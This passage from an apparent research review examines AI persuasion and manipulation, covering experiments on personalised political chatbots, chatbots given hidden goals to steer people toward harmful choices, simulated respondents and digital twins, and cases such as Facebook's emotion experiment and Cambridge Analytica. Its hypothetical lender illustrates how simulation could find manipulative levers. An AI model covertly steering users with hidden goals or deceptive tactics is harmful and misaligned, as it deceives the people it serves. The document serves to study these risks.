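where $z$ puts both scores on a common scale. A person one standard deviation above average and an ad at the average would have a mismatch of 1. How well the ad matched the reader helped predict her rating, even after the researchers allowed for differences between people and between ads.

But people can call an ad persuasive without changing their minds. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, caution that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion. The study of Facebook ads also compares ads that match their readers with ads that are a bad match. A well-matched ad may beat a badly matched one and still do no better than an ad written for everybody.

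### What a chatbot gains from personal details

By far the largest test of personalisation is the political chatbot experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 adults in Britain discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

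They personalised the chatbots in three ways. Some chatbots received the person's initial rating and her written reasons for it. Others had trained on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party. In the third version, a separate model used all of these details to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade her. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Most of the other changes that the researchers tested added several times as much:

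| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal details about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training the language model | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the best of several replies (open-source chatbots) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

The instruction to use facts made the chatbots more persuasive than either a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible or any prompt based on a psychological theory of persuasion. Two of the theory-based prompts made the chatbots less persuasive than the plain instruction did. They used methods that depend on paying attention to the individual, namely moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and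 personal stories.

One of the larger gains came from a behaviour model. The researchers trained this reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given everything the two sides had said so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open-source chatbot from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. On commercial chatbots it added only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts varied less. Modelling how people in general react to a conversation therefore increased persuasion more than using information about the individual did, though only slightly more on commercial chatbots.

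The figure of 0.43 points excludes tailoring based on what a person writes during the conversation. Any chatbot learns something about her from her messages and can answer the objections she raises. The experiment measured the added effect of giving the chatbot a file on her. The 3-point advantage of a conversation over a written message may come partly from tailoring during the conversation and partly from the conversation being longer. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

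Some indirect evidence suggests that a conversation already contains most of what a profile would reveal. In Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues' *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness. In some conversations the chatbot was secretly pursuing another aim, and in some it had a detailed profile of the user. The researchers later gave four language models the transcripts and each person's initial opinion, and asked them to predict the person's final opinion. GPT-4o's predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.460, and at 0.453 when it was also given the person's demographics, personality scores and values. Only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, improved noticeably with this information, from 0.384 to 0.424.

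These models had not been trained for the task, and a model trained for it might make better use of a profile. Predicting how much someone will change their mind is also easier than finding words that would change it more. Still, a company that hoped to find susceptible people by giving their profiles to an off-the-shelf chatbot would have gained little here.

### Hidden goals and psychological tactics

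Other researchers have tested chatbots with hidden goals, because a chatbot that openly argues for a policy isn't manipulating anyone by most definitions. Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people made-up situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a friend. Each situation came with four options, one that suited the person described and three that would harm her in some way. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

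One version of the chatbot was designed to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the hidden goal alone, 41.5 percent with the tactics added and 12.8 percent with the helpful chatbot. In the financial situations, the rate was about 60 percent with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 28 or 36 percent with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures).

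The list of tactics may even have made the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9 percent of the people who faced a chatbot with the tactics mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 percent of those whose chatbot had only the hidden goal.

This experiment can't show what knowledge of the person adds, because all three chatbots had each participant's scores on a short personality test. The chatbot given a hidden goal but no list of tactics was also told to reason about the person's beliefs and emotions, and to consider the vulnerabilities that go with their personality. With those instructions, a language model trained on a great deal of writing about persuasion may not need a list of tactics. And with 233 people spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the tactics.

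A larger study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a version of the model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had the hidden goal but was instead told not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The rest read cards with one-sided information.

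A separate language model checked the replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies when the instructions called for them, and in 8.8 percent when Gemini had only the hidden goal and no instruction to use them.

The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference to what people did. In the policy conversations, both versions changed more minds than the cards and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but there was no significant difference between the two versions. In the investment conversations, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's existing leanings, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to invest part of their bonus. But it reversed more preferences between supplements than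 the other version or the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual tactics. People were less likely to come round to Gemini's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Shen and colleagues had a similar result when they applied several automated measures of manipulation to their transcripts. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how far people's opinions moved, and the correlation was just 0.14.

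These results don't show whether the tactics would work better if they were chosen using a model of the person targeted. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation to future research, so their averages cover everyone who encountered a given tactic. An appeal to fear could put most people off but work on an anxious minority, and its average effect could still be near zero. A sender who had estimated the effect separately for different kinds of people could use the appeal only on those it works on.

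### Slowing the AI to human speed

Hölbling and colleagues combined seven earlier studies, published by May 2025, and found no overall difference in how well chatbots and people persuade. Only one of the 12 comparisons in those studies involved an AI that personalised its arguments.

Newer models have a clear lead over human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with several kinds of human persuader in written conversations about British policy. The AI, instructed to persuade by providing information, moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Many of them then returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said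 in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive by 4.1 points.

The researchers also limited the AI to roughly human speed and length. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers cut the AI's replies to about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

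The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. People who talked to the slower AI gave lower ratings to its arguments and to how much they had learned. Their sense that it understood them was also lower, but by only about half as much.

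Attending to the individual didn't seem to make the human persuaders more effective. In 71 percent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on information.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. They matched an AI that made more than twice as many, so they must have had some other advantage. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

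The result also does not show that the AI won by informing people well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a rapid stream of long messages may leave a reader less time to think of objections. Readers were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. In the 2025 experiments, instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts had lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. Persuasion by volume can therefore weaken a person's judgement even if the chatbot has no information about her.

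In a separate experiment, the AI was also better than human canvassers at raising donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

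Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no effect on a new decision about donating. A sender who wants to keep someone persuaded may need to contact her again, and knowing when she is likely to listen would help.

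### Choosing words and choosing people

In the 2025 chatbot experiments, the average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the 0.43 points from personal details were about a twentieth of the effect. In the 2026 experiments, the AI moved people by about 14 points at full speed, and limiting its speed and length reduced that by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. The two fractions come from different models and designs, but the gap is wide. For written political argument, volume and information matter more than knowing the reader.

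That conclusion applies to the choice of words. Participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so none of these experiments measured how much a campaign would gain by choosing its audience, which could be a good deal. The researchers estimated in 2025 that their most persuasive combination of methods would move the average person by 15.9 points, but people who disagreed at the outset by 26.5. Those people had further to move, which may explain part of the difference. A campaign that wanted to shift as many opinions as possible would still benefit from finding them, and to do so it would need to know only what people already think. The gain from knowledge in the New York reminders was of the same kind, since the college would have used it to choose recipients, not to rewrite the texts.

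The chatbots also had fairly limited information about the people they talked to, only their ages, party loyalties, personality scores and a few sentences of opinion. No trial described here gave a persuader anything like a lender's records of overdrafts, app use and responses to earlier offers, so the small gain from personal details may be a poor guide to how much such records would help a persuader.

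It may also matter that everyone in these experiments was arguing. A chatbot can give anyone useful facts in an argument about housing policy. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could influence people only by timing rewards, so it had to predict their next choice. A midnight loan offer is closer to that case because its effect comes from when it arrives.

The two kinds of influence also require different amounts of attention. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were being paid to take a survey. Few people are likely to talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long of their own accord, whereas a customer can accept a well-timed loan offer in seconds.

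## Simulated people as a way to find levers without experiments

A lender that wants to test midnight offers has to send some to real customers, who may complain or take loans they regret. A university researcher running the same trial would also need an ethics committee's approval. If a language model could predict how customers would react, the lender could search for levers on its own computers, and nobody outside the company would know until the chosen offer went out. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists similar attractions for honest researchers. Simulated respondents don't get tired, can answer any number of surveys, and can go through harmful scenarios without ethical risk.

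How much a lender could learn this way depends on how well language models predict treatment effects, and two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about that.

### From a profile to a treatment effect

Suppose the lender wants to know whether adding "offer ends tonight" to a letter would sell more loans. It writes a few hundred customer profiles, for example a 34-year-old woman who rents her flat and overdrew her account twice last month. It gives the language model one profile and the letter with the extra line, and asks how likely this person is to apply, from 0 to 100. Then it asks again with the same profile and the letter without the line. The estimated treatment effect is the average difference:

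$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(p_i, m_1) - f(p_i, m_0)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is one of the $n$ profiles, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the letters with and without the line, and $f$ is the language model's answer.

Unlike a trial, a simulation produces an answer for every profile under both conditions. But these answers are guesses about imaginary customers, so the lender still doesn't know which real customers are persuadable.

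The simulation also lacks the protection of random assignment, which in a trial ensures that the hour of an offer reveals nothing about the customer. A language model prompted with a midnight offer may infer that the customer works night shifts or can't sleep, and answer for that kind of person. The midnight and noon answers would then describe different people. Peng and colleagues mention earlier evidence that language models have trouble treating such differences between prompts as random.

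The lender may not have to think of the extra line itself. The Living Library's *Automated Social Science: Language Models as Scientist and Subjects* describes a system that proposes causal relationships and tests them in simulated social interactions. In a simulated auction, the results closely matched auction theory. Real bidders may not follow that theory, so the match doesn't show that the simulation would predict their behaviour.

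### GPT-4's forecasts of 70 experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues compared simulated effects with real ones in a study that *Nature* published in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects, and had GPT-4 answer as the participants might have. The profiles it was given included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to the German newspaper taz's report *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*

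GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different set of experiments, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 couldn't have encountered in training, so the model wasn't just reproducing published results.

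GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, a mistake human forecasters also made. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large studies that each test many interventions for the same purpose. Those correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Doubling every effect wouldn't hurt a lender that only wants the best letter, because it leaves the order of the letters unchanged. A weaker correlation would hurt, but the lender could partly make up for it by drafting more letters. If it drafts $K$ letters and picks the one with the highest predicted effect, the expected true effect of its choice is

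$$E[\tau_{\text{picked}}] = \mu + r\,\sigma\,m_K$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects, $r$ is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula assumes that both kinds of effect are normally distributed. If the average letter has no effect and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the lender can expect these gains:

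| Letters drafted | Gain if $r$ = 0.85 | Gain if $r$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.5 points | 1.9 points |

The lender's real gain is probably closer to the figures in the right-hand column, because the correlation of 0.85 comes from comparing very different experiments, and the effects of different versions of one letter are harder to tell apart. But with 1,000 drafts to choose from, even a poor forecaster could help the lender gain almost 2 points without testing any letters on customers.

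### Ranking harmful messages

Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined whether someone could misuse these forecasts. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, says they tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing collection.

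Refusing to write harmful messages therefore gives only limited protection, since plenty are already online. It would also be hard for a model to refuse only the harmful requests for a ranking, because a health agency deciding which false posts to rebut first would ask for the same ranking as someone deciding which to spread.

Bickley concludes that AI systems may also need safeguards against people using them to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion. A company can enforce such safeguards only if it runs the model and sees the requests. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations using prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. For these models, the decision to release them matters more than which requests they refuse.

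### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026) judged simulated respondents much less favourably in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention was telling people how many scientists agree about climate change, and another was having them write a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which meant completing a task that got up to eight trees planted.

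Li and Ji had three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answer for every participant, using a profile of that person. They scored these answers both on realism, meaning how close they came to the person's real answers, and on how close the resulting treatment effects came to the real effects. They scored two simple regressions the same way for comparison. All outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100.

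| | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 and 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models were almost as realistic as the regressions, but their errors in treatment effects were about twice as large.

The regressions had a big advantage because Li and Ji fitted them separately to human data from each condition. This method needs data on how people reacted to an intervention, so it can't be used on one that nobody has tried. The comparison shows how much accuracy an organisation loses by simulating an experiment instead of running it.

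Part of the error in the last column is also due to chance. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, there were only about 80 people per condition in each country. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect forecast would miss the effects measured in each country by about 3 points on average. The regressions may have done nearly as well as any forecast could, but chance alone doesn't explain the language models' 9-point error.

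Li and Ji then chose new prompts by comparing simulated answers with those of people who had received no intervention, as someone without experimental data would have to. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included six real answers from similar people, but it made the simulated treatment effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

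Another prompt told the models to infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It didn't make the answers consistently more realistic, but it improved the estimates of treatment effects in 8 of the 9 combinations. The average error fell to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, close to that of the regressions. So even small models can produce much better estimates with the right prompt, but the realism of the answers isn't a reliable way to find it. A lender with records from a few old trials could choose the prompt that best reproduces their results.

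The errors were largest for tree planting, the only outcome that involved behaviour. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with planting trees (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The models seemed to predict people's actions from their beliefs, although real people often don't act on what they believe.

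Results from rewritten interventions supported this explanation. When Li and Ji reversed the argument about scientific agreement, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, so the model was responding to the argument. The error for tree planting did not follow this pattern. It grew by 3.5 points when they removed the persuasive content and shrank by 1.3 points when they reversed the argument.

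This is a serious weakness for a lender, which cares about what customers do. The models also estimated effects better for interventions that appealed to group norms than for ones that asked people to imagine a situation. Li and Ji suggest that norms are more often put into words, whereas participants imagining a situation draw on experiences that the text doesn't contain. A midnight offer works through tiredness and worry, which the offer doesn't mention, so simulated customers are probably more useful for choosing an offer's wording than its timing.

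### Why a model can predict answers but miss the change

A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so its error is the difference between two errors. If a model's prediction is too high by $b_1$ with the message and by $b_0$ without it, then

$$\hat\tau - \tau = b_1 - b_0$$

Suppose 40 percent of customers would apply without the line "offer ends tonight" and 42 percent would apply with it. A model that predicts 60 and 62 percent is 20 points too high on both rates but gets the 2-point effect exactly right. Another model that predicts 41 and 47 percent is much closer on both rates, but its predicted effect of 6 points is three times the real one.

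Individual answers are an even poorer guide, because most of the error comes from differences between people that have nothing to do with the message. In Li and Ji's study, that error was about 25 points. If a message moves everyone by 2 points, a model that ignores the message adds at most 2 points to its error. A user who judges the model by its realism could easily miss those 2 points, which are all that someone looking for levers wants to know.

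### How both studies could be right

Ashokkumar and colleagues' main result is a correlation, while Li and Ji report how many points the predictions were off by. Suppose four messages have true effects of 1, 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 3.25 points, the same as if the model had predicted no effect for any message. A model that doubles effects, as GPT-4 roughly did, can therefore rank messages very well even if its predictions are useless for judging how well each message works.

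Other differences probably matter too. GPT-4 is larger than the models Li and Ji used. It was also simulating Americans taking surveys, while theirs had to cover 62 countries and an outcome that involved real effort. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome of published field experiments about 78 percent of the time, but did worse on studies about gender or set outside the West. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared effects across 70 different experiments, while Li and Ji's 11 interventions all had the same aim, which may make their effects harder to tell apart. The weaker results on the megastudies fit this explanation.

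Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by running the same models on both sets of experiments and reporting both measures. They could use a few of the human results to correct the inflated effects, then check the corrected predictions against the rest. If GPT-4 then predicted the climate experiments' effects on beliefs well but still failed on tree planting, the main obstacle would be predicting behaviour, not the size of the model. Li and Ji say that larger, newer or fine-tuned models might do better than theirs. All four models are well behind today's best, so both studies may underestimate what a lender could do now.

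### Models trained on human choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (trained further) the open-weight language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. This took about five days on a single graphics processor. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

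Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices were not in its training data. On the loss measure that Dezfouli and colleagues used to train their networks, Centaur averaged 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, while the others gave 56 or 57 percent. It also predicted choices well in a task where people learned by trial and error which of three options paid best, although its training data included such tasks only with other numbers of options.

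In another test, Centaur took part in experiments by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In one two-option task, it earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. A program that learns to steer people by practising on a copy of them, as in the laboratory experiments, needs a copy that can respond to its own earlier choices as people would. Centaur's developers suggest using it to find the experimental designs with the largest effects, which would help psychologists and anyone searching for levers.

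But Binz and colleagues mostly tested whether Centaur could predict a person's next choice from her earlier ones, which doesn't show that it can predict the effect of a new intervention. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires carefully examining its training data.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on data closer to what a lender would want. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments, along with each person's demographic details. In experiments that weren't in the training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 percent better than before fine-tuning, and 13 percent better than GPT-4o's.

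Their score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. The averages of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance. If $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the distances with and without the intervention, then

$$|\hat\tau - \tau| \le W_1 + W_0$$

A perfect score, meaning a distance of zero, would therefore guarantee the right treatment effect. But on a scale where answers run from 0 to 1, Kolluri and colleagues put the best achievable distance at about 0.1, and uniform guessing at 0.2. With a distance of 0.1 in both conditions, the effect could be wrong by as much as 0.2, a fifth of the scale. The real errors may be far smaller, but we can't tell from the score.

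Another result from Kolluri and colleagues would be more valuable to a company. When they trained a model on some of an experiment's conditions, its predictions for the other conditions improved by 71 percent. A lender with records of how customers responded to 20 letters could try the same approach to predict responses to a new letter. The researchers have released their data, models and code.

### Copies of particular people

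A company might prefer to simulate its actual customers with digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about one person and answers as that person would. Investors are interested in the idea. Peng and colleagues report that a startup called Simile recently raised $100 million.

Peng and colleagues made simulated twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Of these people, 1,784 then took part in new studies. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20. Twins that had only demographic details reached 0.145. On a measure of how close the answers were, the full twins scored 0.748 and the demographic ones 0.746, while random guessing scored 0.629. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3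 Pro, didn't improve the results overall.

The twins' answers varied less than those of the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers also relied heavily on demographic stereotypes and were more favourable to technology than those of the people they represented.

The twins were also too rational, which matters because manipulators look for weaknesses in people's judgement. For example, the twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect the twins learned the well-known result from published descriptions in their training data. If so, someone using twins to look for levers would mostly find ones psychologists have already described.

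The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, who may be the people a predatory lender most wants to reach. This inaccuracy gives them a little protection from the lender. But a debt charity that used twins to find out whom the offers harm would also get its least reliable results for them.

Twins may work better if they have a record of how the person responded to similar messages. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of anti-smoking messages by 301 young smokers. Each twin had seven of a smoker's ratings and predicted three others. The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49 percent of the time, compared with at most 39 percent for models without the smoker's earlier ratings. But some of the improvement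 may come from people's rating habits. If a smoker rates every message "very helpful", her ratings are easy to predict, but they don't show which message would help her quit.

Targeting relies on differences in how people respond to the same message, which statisticians call interactions. *The AI interviewer* reports that researchers who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Simulated people are therefore probably more useful for finding which message works on average than for finding whom it works on.

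### Simulating first and testing afterwards

Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to decide which ideas are worth testing on people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* also calls simulated respondents an unreliable replacement for human participants, and mainly studies how to use model predictions alongside human data. Ashokkumar and colleagues got their most accurate forecasts by combining GPT-4's predictions with people's.

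A lender could follow the same advice. Detecting a 2-point effect takes roughly 4,000 customers per letter, so testing 1,000 letters would require about 4 million customers. If the lender first used a language model to reduce the list to five letters, about 20,000 customers would be enough, plus a comparison group. Far fewer people would receive a harmful letter during the search, but far fewer could also notice the search and complain.

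## What has been observed in deployed systems

If a lender used simulated customers to find ways to influence real ones, outsiders could observe almost none of it. Public knowledge of companies that model and influence real people comes mostly from one published experiment, a leak, a regulator's investigation and several lawsuits. These sources contain a lot of information about what companies measured, but much less about how much people's behaviour changed.

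### Facebook's experiment on emotions

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. For some users, Facebook hid a share of their friends' positive posts from the News Feed, the page that collects friends' posts. For others, it hid a share of the negative ones. The share ranged from 10 to 90 percent, depending on the user's ID number. Control groups had a similar proportion of posts hidden at random.

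Users who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words. The drop was 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every 1,000. The average participant wrote just under 200 words that week, so the drop amounts to about one fewer positive word every five weeks. The share of negative words rose by 0.04 percentage points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size.

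In standard deviations, Kramer and colleagues put three of these four effects between 0.008 and 0.02 and the fourth at 0.001. The last figure is probably a misprint. For two equal groups with $N$ people in total, the effect size follows from the test statistic $t$:

$$d \approx \frac{2t}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Calculating $d$ from Kramer and colleagues' $t$ of 2.71 and about 310,000 people gives 0.01, and the same calculation reproduces their other three figures. All four effects are tiny either way. They argue that the effects still matter because mood is hard to shift and because even the smallest effect would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

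The effect on how much users wrote was less famous than the effect on their moods, but larger. Hiding positive posts from users' feeds reduced the number of words they wrote by 3.3 percent, while hiding negative posts reduced it by only 0.3 percent. A company that earns money from user activity would have more use for this finding than for the one about moods.

Facebook assigned users to groups by ID number and had no model of who was easily influenced, so the experiment measured only an average effect. Some users may have responded far more strongly than average. Others may have toned down a cheerful post because their friends seemed glum, without feeling worse themselves. Facebook treated users' agreement to its general data policy as consent, and the journal's editor later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about this.

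### The leaked document on teenagers' moods

The leaked 2017 Facebook document that Susser and colleagues discuss was about detecting emotions, not changing them. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the 23-page document described how the company could spot "moments when young people need a confidence boost". The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties* reports that sales staff had apparently used it in a pitch to one of Australia's four biggest banks, and people who sell advertising have a reason to exaggerate what it can do.

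In its reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook described the work as an Australian researcher's analysis of how people express themselves, based on anonymous and aggregated data. Facebook denied using the work to target ads or offering any tool for targeting people by emotional state. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

A former employee contradicted this eight years later. Wynn-Williams (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, told the US Senate that the company systematically identified when teenagers were in a fragile state and sold advertisers access to them. She cites a patent application for inferring traits such as emotional stability, and a 2016 guide for advertisers on how to "tap into emotions". Neither document proves her claim, because companies patent many things they never build and advertisers have long appealed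 to emotions. Her own account of common practice is better evidence, though she is a declared critic as well as an insider.

Both accounts could be partly true. A system that shows each ad to the people most likely to click could reach teenagers when they are unhappy, even if advertisers could not select an emotional category.

Facebook could probably have roughly detected when people felt low, since the word counts that Kramer and colleagues used correlate with people's own reports of their well-being. But to learn whether ads sold more at those moments, Facebook would have had to show them at random moments and compare the responses. No such comparison has become public, so the size of the effect is unknown.

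### What Cambridge Analytica had and what it sold

Cambridge Analytica made bolder claims, and investigators later searched its computers. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reports in a final letter to Parliament what it learned from 31 servers, 42 laptops and other computers, and over 300,000 documents.

The psychologist Aleksandr Kogan built a Facebook app with a personality quiz, which about 300,000 people used. The app also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in total by Facebook's estimate. By relating quiz results to Facebook "likes", Kogan could predict the personalities of people who had never taken the quiz. His company supplied data on about 30 million American voters. Cambridge Analytica matched them by name, date of birth and location to its existing files, scored the voters on partisanship and other criteria, and grouped similar people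 as possible audiences for political ads.

Its marketing material promised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration and listed some of the data that the company held in September 2015:

| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer records from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
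| Consumer records from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Personality profiles | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five, and each of them would have had about 4,100 data points. The list may be incomplete, but it makes the promise look doubtful.

Staff tried out standard models from free, widely used software, and the ICO found no proprietary technology. It judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data than for people in it. Internal messages show that some employees doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public statements.

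Tailoring ads to personality persuades less when personality is predicted poorly. Suppose a campaign has one ad that works better on anxious people and another that works better on calm people by the same amount. If choosing by a voter's true personality would add $g$ points of persuasion, choosing by a prediction that has a correlation of $r$ with it adds about $r \times g$. With a correlation of 0.3, a gain of 1 point shrinks to about 0.3.

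These scores also described voters but did not measure an ad's effect on them. The ICO mentions campaigns that sorted voters by "persuadability", in connection with AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed ads for Cambridge Analytica's parent company. It doesn't explain how anyone estimated persuadability. If the firms estimated it from polls or past votes, they may have targeted undecided people whom the ads did not affect.

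The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't determine which data each campaign had used. It concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the company had received only data about American voters. Nobody has measured an effect on votes. There is evidence that personal data were collected carelessly and on a large scale, but not that the company could control minds, as it was reputed to do.

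### A betting company and its best customers

Sky Betting and Gaming, a British company, used customer data in a way closer to the lender's. A gambling addict sued it over its 2017–2019 marketing and won in the High Court in 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the evidence showed that the company tracked about 500 continuously updated facts about each customer's behaviour. It used propensity models, which predict how likely a customer is to do something, and fed customers' responses to its advertising back into its marketing.

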